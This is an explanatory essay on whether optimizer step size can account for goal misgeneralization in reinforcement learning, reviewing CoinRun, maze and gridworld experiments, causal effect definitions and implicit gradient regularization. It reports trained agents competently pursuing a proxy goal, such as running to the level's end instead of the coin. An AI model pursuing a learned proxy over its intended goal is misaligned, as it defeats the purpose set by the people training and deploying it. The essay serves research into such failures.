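# Why reinforcement-learning goal misgeneralization cases resist attribution to optimizer step size

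## Wrong goals, step size and what an attribution must show

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward, and changes in ways that earn it more. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and then moved the coin. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

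The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. Something else must therefore have determined which goal the agent learned. One candidate is the optimizer's *step size*, or learning rate, which scales each change to the agent's neural network. Experiments on fixed datasets give this idea some support, since they show networks reaching different solutions at different step sizes. The documented cases of goal misgeneralization neither support nor refute it, partly because of how researchers trained those agents and partly because of what it takes to attribute a learned goal to any cause.

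Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers train frontier AI systems in several stages, including reinforcement learning, and design some of those stages to shape the values the system will act on. Developers would therefore want to know if a routine numerical setting could affect the goals such a system ends up pursuing. If the setting matters only because it changes what the system experiences in training, the remedy is to change that experience.

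### How the agents learn

An agent's *policy* is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent plays using its current policy, which produces a *rollout*, a record of what it saw, what it did and what reward it received. An optimizer then updates the network's parameters (its weights) so that actions that turned out well become more likely. The agent plays again with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

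The CoinRun agent has two parts. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The *advantage* is the difference between the reward that followed an action and the critic's estimate, and it measures whether the action turned out well.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the training algorithm behind the CoinRun result, usually shortened to PPO. It makes several passes over each batch of rollouts before collecting more, which is economical but risks pulling the policy too far on old evidence. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one, as a ratio $r_t$, and maximizes

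$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is the *clip range*. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the objective offers no gain for making a good action more than 20 percent likelier than it was. The clip matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clip range and −0.39 with no restraint at all. But the clip only removes the incentive to go further. A single large update can still overshoot the range, so step size keeps its influence under PPO. The objective also contains an *entropy bonus*, a small extra term for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which maintains exploration.

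In the CoinRun experiments, the optimizer made three passes over each batch of experience, with eight minibatches per pass. This gave 24 updates before the agent gathered the next batch, and the cycle ran thousands of times over 200 million game steps.

### The coin and the end of the level

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts on the far left and the coin lies on the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and an episode ends when the agent collects it, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000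 training levels and some even with 16,000.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, which gave it plenty of opportunity to acquire general skill at the game. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level in training, but at a random reachable spot in testing. The *intended goal* is the coin, because the agent is rewarded for reaching it. The right-hand end of the level is a *proxy goal*, something that coincided with the intended goal in training.

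Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent earn low reward in the new environment, and that it do so because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". An agent that falls into the first pit on every new level also earns low reward, but that is a failure of capability and not evidence about its goals. To make the distinction formal, they compare two explanations of a recorded path through the environment: it came either from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device", a fixed table that maps observations to actions and has no goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. In a small gridworld, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path heading competently for the wrong square came from an agent, compared with about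 0.07 for a path on which the policy got lost.

Those sums quickly become intractable in environments larger than a gridworld. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted outcomes instead. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, and one that misses the coin and reaches the end has misgeneralized its goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough for it to achieve that goal. Both definitions require competence, so any comparison of step sizes has to account for it. A step size so large that the agent never learns to jump would reduce the number of agents running past the coin, but this would be a loss of capability and not a cure for goal misgeneralization.

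A level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there loses reward, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. In the original CoinRun case α is zero, because running to the end and going for the coin earn the same reward on every training level. The reward therefore cannot favour one goal over the other, which makes CoinRun a clean case but also a hard one to explain. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. When both hold, they write, the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning whatever disposes them toward one fitting solution over another. Step size is part of the training algorithm, so it is a plausible cause, but so are the network's architecture,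 the objective, the batch size and many other things.

### Step size, and the other learning rate

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, computes how the training loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ updates, $g_t$ the gradient of the loss averaged over a minibatch, and $\eta$ the step size. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in this form and uses both "learning rate" and "step size" for $\eta$.

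The CoinRun agents used a refinement of the rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep a running average of each weight's gradient, $\hat m_t$, and another of its square, $\hat v_t$, and update by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \delta},$$

with a tiny constant $\delta$ to prevent division by zero. If every gradient grows tenfold, numerator and denominator grow together and the update hardly changes. Except when gradients are very sparse, $\eta$ is therefore a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move in one update. At the value Langosco and colleagues list, 0.0005, that ceiling is about 0.0005. Where the gradient keeps changing sign, the average in the numerator shrinks and the weight moves less.

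Psychologists also speak of reinforcement learning, but they use "learning rate" to mean how strongly a person revises an estimate after a reward, rather than an optimizer's step size. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the standard model, the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A person holds an estimate $Q$ of what an option is worth, receives reward $r$, and revises the estimate to $Q + \kappa(r - Q)$, where the learning rate $\kappa$ (usually written α in psychology) lies between 0 and 1. Researchers don't set $\kappa$; they infer it afterwards by finding the value that best reproduces the person's choices, and that value depends heavily on the task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people do three learning tasks in a single session.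 The fitted learning rate for good outcomes averaged 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third.

One could also fit a learning rate to a CoinRun agent's behaviour. It would describe how fast the behaviour adjusts to rewards, which depends on the step size but also on the network, the batch size and the game. Brown and Young do something similar when they predict which objects a maze agent will prefer by simulating a few hidden variables, an approach they trace partly to Rescorla's work on associative learning. These variables summarize the agent's preferences and are not its weights. A finding about a fitted learning rate, in people or in machines, is not evidence about the step size $\eta$.

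### Four premises

Someone who claims that step size made an agent learn the wrong goal may mean that the optimizer has its own bias toward some solutions and that step size controls this bias. In that sense, the claim rests on four premises.

1. On the same training data, changing the step size changes which of several well-fitting solutions the optimizer finds.
2. This still holds in reinforcement learning, for the goals that agents learn.
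3. The change in the learned goal comes from that bias and not from a change in the training data.
4. The change exceeds the variation between seeds, among agents that can fairly be compared. (A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its levels.)

The premise about fixed data has the best support. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training finds depends on inductive biases and chance. Barsbey and colleagues trained image classifiers at a range of step sizes and found that those trained with larger steps relied less on spurious features, such as a digit's colour when the task is to read its shape. This result may not carry over to CoinRun, because the original CoinRun training set has no examples that contradict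 the spurious feature. In the study's artificial datasets, between 2.5 and 10 percent of the training examples did, and Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how networks trained with large step sizes handle them.

Reinforcement learning adds complications that are absent when training on a fixed set of labelled images. The advantage that PPO optimizes depends on the critic, which is still learning, so the target moves during training. It is also unclear whether the step size is supposed to explain the actor's goal or the critic's. Langosco and colleagues tested their trained agent on levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The actor and critic share most of a network and learned from the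 same rollouts, and the published settings list a single learning rate. Yet the actor learned the proxy "go right" and the critic learned "go to the wall". Step size may well have influenced both, but a setting they share cannot by itself account for the difference between them.

Chance could also explain a difference in goals between agents trained at different step sizes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With only one agent per step size, a similar difference could appear even if step size had no effect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured preference separately from capability,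 which they measured by the average number of moves an agent needed to reach an object (about 4 after training, 96 for random play). A comparison of step sizes needs to do the same, because an agent with a small step size may simply have learned less by a given point in training, and a difference in apparent goals may then be a difference in skill.

### Total, direct and data-mediated effects

The remaining premise, about data, has no counterpart when the dataset is fixed. In CoinRun, the level generator determines which levels appear, but the rollouts also depend on which parts of those levels the agent reaches and how often it dies, so they are *policy-dependent data*. Step size affects how much each update changes the policy. The changed policy then gathers different data, which train the next policy. Langosco and colleagues note more generally that in online reinforcement learning, updating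 the policy shifts the training distribution.

Statisticians have terms for the effects of a cause that works along two routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's *total effect* is the difference between patients who get it and patients who don't when all of them take aspirin as they please, which is what a plain trial measures. Its *direct effect* is the difference it makes when everyone's aspirin intake is held fixed.

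In the case at hand the drug is the step size, the aspirin is the stream of rollouts, and the outcome $Y$ is the learned goal, measured for instance as the share of test levels on which a competent agent runs past the coin. For two step sizes $\eta$ and $\eta^*$, the total effect is

$$E[Y_{\eta}] - E[Y_{\eta^*}],$$

where each agent gathers its own data. The direct effect, given some fixed stream of data $z$, is

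$$E[Y_{\eta,z}] - E[Y_{\eta^*,z}].$$

The *data-mediated effect* is the part that arises because step size changed the data. Pearl defines it by keeping the cause at its old value and changing only the intermediate. Here, that means training at $\eta^*$ on the data that an agent with step size $\eta$ would have gathered. In a linear system, this effect equals the total effect minus the direct effect, but neural networks are not linear, so the subtraction can give the wrong value.

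To show that step size affects the learned goal, an experimenter only needs to establish a total effect. This means training enough agents at each of several step sizes, checking that they are comparably competent, and testing whether their goals differ by more than seeds would produce. The premise about data is unnecessary here because the claim doesn't depend on how the effect came about. The claim about the optimizer's implicit bias requires a direct effect, which a total effect of any size cannot establish. If larger steps made an agent's early play more erratic, for example, it might touch the coin from more angles and learn to recognize it. Step size would then have changed the goal by changing the data, even if the optimizer had no bias among solutions that fit the same data.

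The two claims also lead to different predictions. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The pill's total effect depends on how likely women in a given population are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is biological and carries over from one population to another. A real optimizer bias might likewise carry over from CoinRun to other games, and perhaps to other kinds of training. An effect that runs through the rollouts depends on what the agent can find in a particular game and how it explores.

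Even a direct effect can depend on which data are held fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. The treatment therefore has a direct effect if aspirin is held at a normal dose, but none if it is held at zero. A step-size bias could likewise appear on rollouts from a large-step agent but not on those from a small-step agent, so a claim of direct effect has to specify the data on which it holds.

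## Learning rates and training levels in the documented cases

None of the five reports in the table below compares agents trained on the same task at different step sizes, so they cannot be used to estimate even the total effect of step size. The experiments mostly varied the training levels instead, often with large effects. In CoinRun, for example, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Experiments at a single step size cannot show that the levels explain everything or that step size hardly matters.

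### The published settings

Three of the teams trained CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues did so first, and Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the original recipe to train a standard agent, then compared it with one trained by their proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

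The other two teams used mazes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt three of the original tasks as small gridworlds. Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape.

| Study and task | Algorithm and optimizer | Learning rate | Seeds | What the researchers varied | Other learning rates reported |
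|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues: CoinRun, two mazes, Keys and Chests | PPO, Adam | 0.0005 | Several, number not given | Share of levels with a random coin; region containing the cheese; objects at test time | None |
| Shah and colleagues: CoinRun | V-MPO, RMSProp | 0.0001 | 10 | Range of coin positions | None for this game |
| Shah and colleagues: Monster Gridworld | V-MPO, Adam | 0.0002 | 10, best and worst dropped | Length of training episodes | None for this game |
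| Shah and colleagues: Tree Gridworld | V-MPO, Adam | 0.0001 | Several, one shown | Minimum regrowth rate of trees | None for this game |
| Armstrong and colleagues: CoinRun | Not given | Not given | Not given | Method of inferring the reward | None |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: three gridworlds | PPO, Adam | 0.00005 | 8 in one maze task, 3 in the longest runs | α; selection of levels; length of training; encoding of the input | None |
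| Brown and Young: mazes | PPO, optimizer not named | 0.0001 | 1 per training sequence | Goal objects, their order, distractors | 0.03, for a model of the agents' preferences |

V-MPO, like PPO, trains the policy on the agent's recent rollouts. RMSProp, like Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. In Monster Gridworld the agent collects apples and dodges monsters, and in Tree Gridworld it chops trees that grow back more slowly when few are left.

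Shah and colleagues used different learning rates in different games, but the networks and available goals also differed. The 0.03 in Brown and Young's appendix is the learning rate they used after training to fit a statistical model to the agents' preferences. So none of these reports gives results at a second learning rate on the same task. Other researchers may have published a sweep, and any of these teams may have tried several rates before settling on one. But that tuning would not have revealed much about goals, because people usually tune a learning rate by watching the training reward, which in the original CoinRun levels is the same for either goal.

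The learning rates in the table also aren't directly comparable, because the minibatch sizes differed. Langosco and colleagues used minibatches of 2,048 game steps, Brown and Young used 64, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 8,192 (batches of 32,768 split into four). A larger minibatch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, so training at a rate of 0.0001 with one minibatch size is not equivalent to training at the same rate with another.

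The closest comparison of learning rates is between the two CoinRun experiments that published them. Shah and colleagues used one-fifth of the original experiment's rate of 0.0005, and their agent also ran to the end of the level. It earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was evidently picking up coins by accident. The failure therefore does not depend on a rate of exactly 0.0005.

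These results don't settle whether step size affects how often the failure occurs. Shah and colleagues also changed the algorithm and the optimizer, gave the network a memory, used almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000, and kept the best-scoring version of the agent from each training run. Any of these changes could have masked an effect of step size. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end, while Shah and colleagues averaged the reward, so even a sizeable difference in the failure rate could go unnoticed.

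### Why the reports contain no sweep

Langosco and colleagues aimed to define goal misgeneralization, demonstrate it for the first time and begin studying its causes, but they left the factors that influence it mostly to future work. Shah and colleagues wanted further examples, from gridworlds to a large language model. One set of working hyperparameters (the numerical settings researchers choose before training) is enough to show that a failure exists, so a second learning rate would not have helped to demonstrate the failure or find more examples.

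An aim of this kind also affects which cases get published. On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, a reader asked how hard it had been to find the examples of goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' paper. The reader was told that two examples, a 3D navigation agent and a language model, were found "in the wild" without coaxing. Researchers designed the CoinRun and gridworld environments, by contrast, to bring the failure out. Someone designing such a case will keep settings under which the failure appears, so the published learning rates are not a fair sample of the rates at which it might or might not have appeared.

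Some of the settings probably came from existing code. Langosco and colleagues built on a public codebase for Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun, and may simply have kept its learning rate. Shah and colleagues took most of their CoinRun settings from an earlier V-MPO study of Atari games, but they list the optimizer and the learning rate as changes. They therefore chose the learning rate of 0.0001 themselves, though they don't explain why. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version of Langosco and colleagues' network and trained it at a tenth of the original learning rate, also without explanation.

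For CoinRun, cost was a real obstacle. Each training run took about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. Five learning rates with ten seeds each would need 50 runs, or

$$5 \times 10 \times 30 = 1{,}500 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

which is about two months on a single GPU. Repeating the sweep with random coins in 2 percent of the levels would double the bill. That is a lot to ask of a project whose authors met through the AI Safety Camp and whose main purpose was to show that the failure exists.

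The gridworlds take much less compute. A standard run on the two simpler tasks took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about 40 minutes on an A100, a newer GPU, so 50 runs would have taken some 33 hours. Their published experiments used almost 3,900 GPU-hours in all, which they spent comparing ways of selecting training levels. Brown and Young trained 298 agents but gave each one a different sequence of goals and distractors, since they wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Both groups could have compared learning rates with the compute they had, but they were studying other questions.

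### What the researchers changed instead

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. At 2 percent, or roughly 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, agents already went for the coin far more reliably, and higher shares helped further. As a baseline, they estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would still run into some coins. The agent trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, so it may not have been wholly indifferent to the coin.

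Agents often get the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got it on 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, but a crude policy that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it on 55.50 percent. They think the gap probably reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so better survival alone can add a few points to the coin count. They also watched the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

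In their own CoinRun experiment, Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth went on to collect them throughout the level. The researchers describe this as mild diversity, which is true of distance but may not be true of α. They placed coins at intervals of a tenth of the level, so the rightmost fifth contains three positions, two of them short of the end. Up to two-thirds of the training levels could therefore have been distinguishing, although an agent running to the end would still have hit some of those coins by chance. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, 2 percent was enough, but those coins could be anywhere in the level.

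Training can also leave out a situation because episodes end too soon. In Monster Gridworld, shields are worth collecting while monsters are present, and apples are worth collecting once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. These agents kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

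The proxy was harder to remove in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear from size 1 to size 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent surprised the researchers by continuing to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is odd on a simple view of α, since the cheese is sometimes away from the corner in any region larger than 1. But the value of α always depends on which proxy one has in mind, and a looser version, such as heading for the upper right and then looking for cheese, perhaps loses very little reward on those levels.

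A second maze experiment removed location as a factor. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random, and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 test trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Because these trials all tested the same agent, they show that it clearly favoured colour, but not how reliably training at a learning rate of 0.0005 produces such agents, let alone training at another rate. Brown and Young's agents, trained at a fifth of that rate, tended to favour shape, but their network and images also differed, so one cannot attribute the contrast to step size.

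In the keys-and-chests task, the proxy and the reward did not match perfectly even in training. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys was nearly always worthwhile. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

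### The sweep of α

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training levels most systematically. They varied α from 0.001 percent to 10 percent in three tasks, with 0 and 100 percent as reference points. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the corner where the cheese usually lies. In Cheese on a Dish, it is the dish the cheese usually lies on. The third task is their version of Keys and Chests, which has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels.

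Under standard training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10 percent in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the agents had learned the wrong goal. Agents below the threshold still did well on ordinary levels, and in the two cheese tasks they reliably reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels.

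Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried training methods that select levels with high *regret*, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly on the levels where the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often in training. With α at 1 percent in Cheese in the Corner, every version of the method produced agents that went for the cheese. One version also edits levels, and when its edits could move the cheese, it succeeded even from a starting α of zero, though by then the agent was training on plenty of distinguishing levels. But the approach depends on good estimates of regret. In Keys and Chests, the level-editing version did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results.

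Comparing the CoinRun result with the gridworld thresholds does not isolate the effect of step size. In CoinRun, a 2 percent share of rare levels was enough for Langosco and colleagues at a learning rate of 0.0005, whereas two of the gridworld tasks needed about 10 percent at a tenth of that rate. Agents may learn more from rare levels when the steps are larger, but Cheese on a Dish needed only about 1 percent at the same low rate, so a change of task can by itself produce a tenfold difference. The two teams also used different clip ranges (0.2 and 0.1) and, on the cheese tasks, entropy bonuses that differ by a factor of ten. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero, so less than 2 percent might have been enough.

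### How a proxy survives when distinguishing levels are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a small share α of distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a proxy. Suppose that the return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less) lies between 0 and 1 on every level, and that a policy passes training if its average return on the training levels is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes and still pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, at the expense of the intended goal (Theorem 1).

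The proof is short. Take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level. On ordinary levels it also earns the full intended return, because that is what makes them ordinary. On a distinguishing level it may lose everything, but it cannot lose more than 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

and it passes. Now suppose that a share β of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and that on each of them perfect pursuit of the proxy can cost more than some amount C. A policy that incurs those losses falls short by more than βC on average. With α near zero and β near one, a nearly perfect training score can go together with failure on almost every new level.

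The theorem shows only that a proxy policy is among those training could produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they did not model the inductive bias that would determine which policy training does produce. The theorem involves no optimizer and so no step size, except perhaps through ε.

How close training gets to the best return depends partly on how long it lasts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on Cheese on a Dish beyond the usual 200 million steps, and with α at 0.1 percent, agents under standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower values of α the gains tailed off, even with 1.5 billion steps. Step size also affects how far training gets in a given time, so it could determine whether ε ends up above or below α. That would be a total effect of step size on the learned goal, but it would come from incomplete learning rather than from an optimizer's bias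 among solutions that fit equally well.

When α is zero, more thorough optimization cannot help in this way, because α ≤ ε holds even if ε is zero. An agent with a perfect training score can therefore still pursue the proxy.

### Why a large data effect leaves room for step size

Suppose, to take invented figures, that at a learning rate of 0.0005, 90 percent of CoinRun agents run past the coin if it never moved in training, and 5 percent do if it moved in 2 percent of the levels. At 0.0001, suppose the figures are 50 percent and 5 percent. Someone who trains only at 0.0005 will correctly find that the levels make a difference of 85 points, but will miss the 40-point effect of step size, which in this example appears only when the levels leave the goal ambiguous. The results at 0.0005 would be the same if step size had no effect, so finding a large effect of the levels doesn't rule out an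 effect of step size.

The original CoinRun levels, with α at zero, did not determine which goal the agent would learn. Yet Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across several seeds, which would be surprising if it were due to chance alone. Some inductive bias must have favored the end of the level as the goal. They suggest that a proxy might be easier to learn because it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

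To test their method, ACE, Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore 50 test levels without receiving any reward. ACE then compared what the agent had seen there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by picking one of two pictures. That choice provides a single bit of information, which ordinary training does not include. After 100,000 further steps of training on test levels with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin 71.70 percent of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without the human choice, got it 65.42 percent of the time.

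Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. Which goal an agent chose on a given occasion was often inexplicable, though subtle features of the environment may have determined it. Changing the step size might therefore shift the mixture without switching the agent completely from one goal to another.

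The argument from the open goal shows that some inductive bias matters, but it does not show that step size is part of that bias. In a summer-school discussion written up as *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, participants wondered whether an implicit Occam's razor selects simple goals. If it does, and going right is much simpler than recognizing a coin, then the agent might learn the same proxy at every step size that lets it learn to play at all.

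Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran one experiment in which the bias came from how the input was encoded. The agent in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids. One grid marks the cheese's position, and in the main experiments six identical grids mark the dish's. With only one dish grid, even standard training was fairly robust at small values of α. Adding copies made agents much more likely to misgeneralize, although the level generator and the reward stayed the same. The 1 percent threshold for this task therefore applies to agents that receive six copies of the dish grid.

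A simplified calculation suggests why the copies matter. Replace the network with a weighted sum of the seven inputs, start every weight at zero, and use plain gradient descent on a fixed set of levels where the cheese is always on the dish. The seven inputs are then always equal, so their weights all receive the same gradient $g_t$ at each update and grow together. The total weight on the dish, relative to the weight on the cheese, is

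$$\frac{w_{\text{dish}}}{w_{\text{cheese}}} = \frac{-6\,\eta \sum_t g_t}{-\eta \sum_t g_t} = 6.$$

The step size η cancels, so this model has the same strong inductive bias at any step size small enough for training to settle. It learns to rely on the dish six times as much as on the cheese. If step size does influence the goals of real agents, it must do so through something this model leaves out, such as the nonlinearity of a deep network or the agent's effect on its own training data.

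## What step size does when the data are fixed

The step size cancels when each input has a single weight, as in the Cheese on a Dish calculation, but not when weights multiply one another, as they do in any network with more than one layer. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, studied the smallest such case, a model that multiplies its input $x$ by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and trains on a single example with target $y$. The fit is perfect whenever $abx = y$, so the perfect solutions form a curve. Gradient descent took a direct path to the curve with small steps, but with larger steps it took a longer path and ended at a different point, where the weights were smaller overall.

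For example, let $x = y = 1$ and start at $a = 3$, $b = 1$. Vanishingly small steps lead to about (2.85, 0.35), and steps of $\eta = 0.2$ lead to about (2.49, 0.40). Both pairs multiply to 1. Each update multiplies the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ by exactly $1 - \eta^2 r^2 x^2$, where $r = y - abx$ is the current error, so finite steps shrink the imbalance and vanishingly small steps preserve it.

### Finite steps follow a modified loss

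Barrett and Dherin derived a general version of this effect. Vanishingly small steps trace a smooth path called the *gradient flow*, along which the weights $w$ always move in the direction $-\nabla L$, where $L$ is the loss. After a time $\eta$ on this path, the weights are at

$$w - \eta \nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2} H \nabla L + \dots$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss and describes how the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent computes the gradient once and jumps to $w - \eta\nabla L$, so it misses the last term. Since $H\nabla L = \tfrac12 \nabla |\nabla L|^2$, the jump lands away from the flow by $-\tfrac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla|\nabla L|^2$. Spread over the time $\eta$, this is an extra velocity of $-\tfrac{\eta}{4}\nabla|\nabla L|^2$. To leading order, gradient descent therefore follows the gradient flow of a modified loss:

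$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,|\nabla L|^2.$$

The extra term, which Barrett and Dherin call *implicit gradient regularization*, penalizes steep regions in proportion to the step size. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't change which solutions fit perfectly or help the optimizer escape a local minimum. It does change the optimizer's path, and therefore which solution it reaches when many perfect solutions lie side by side. The formula holds only for moderate step sizes, and the upper limit is hard to calculate for a real network.

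Barrett and Dherin trained digit classifiers of six widths at seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. At higher rates, the networks reached flatter regions of the loss surface and classified new digits more accurately. Because the learning rate could have helped in some other way, they also added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, by more than 12 percent.

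The two-weight example cannot show step size changing a model's goal, because every solution on its curve computes the same function and would behave identically on any new input. Suppose instead that the model has two inputs, one for the coin and one for the wall, each with its own pair of weights. Both inputs equal 1 on every training example, and the target is 1. The coin's weights start at (1, 0) and the wall's at (0.5, 0.5). With vanishingly small steps, the trained model puts 44 percent of its total weight on the coin, and with steps of 0.5 it puts 46 percent there. Step size can therefore change what a model relies on even when no training example separates the two features. The shift is small here, and swapping the two inputs' starting weights reverses its direction.

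### The edge of stability

At larger step sizes, curvature limits where the optimizer can stay. *Sharpness* is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, which equals the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each update of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each update moves the weights across the valley floor to a point farther from it than before.

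In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update. Sharpness usually rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered there. The loss fluctuated from one update to the next but kept falling over longer periods. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When the researchers cut the rate to about 0.0067 partway through training, sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off near the new limit of 300.

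Training can avoid the edge, but only slowly. For one image network, the researchers calculated that sharpness would climb from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the gradient flow. Staying below the limit would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates, whereas the network finished training in 329 updates at a rate of 0.16.

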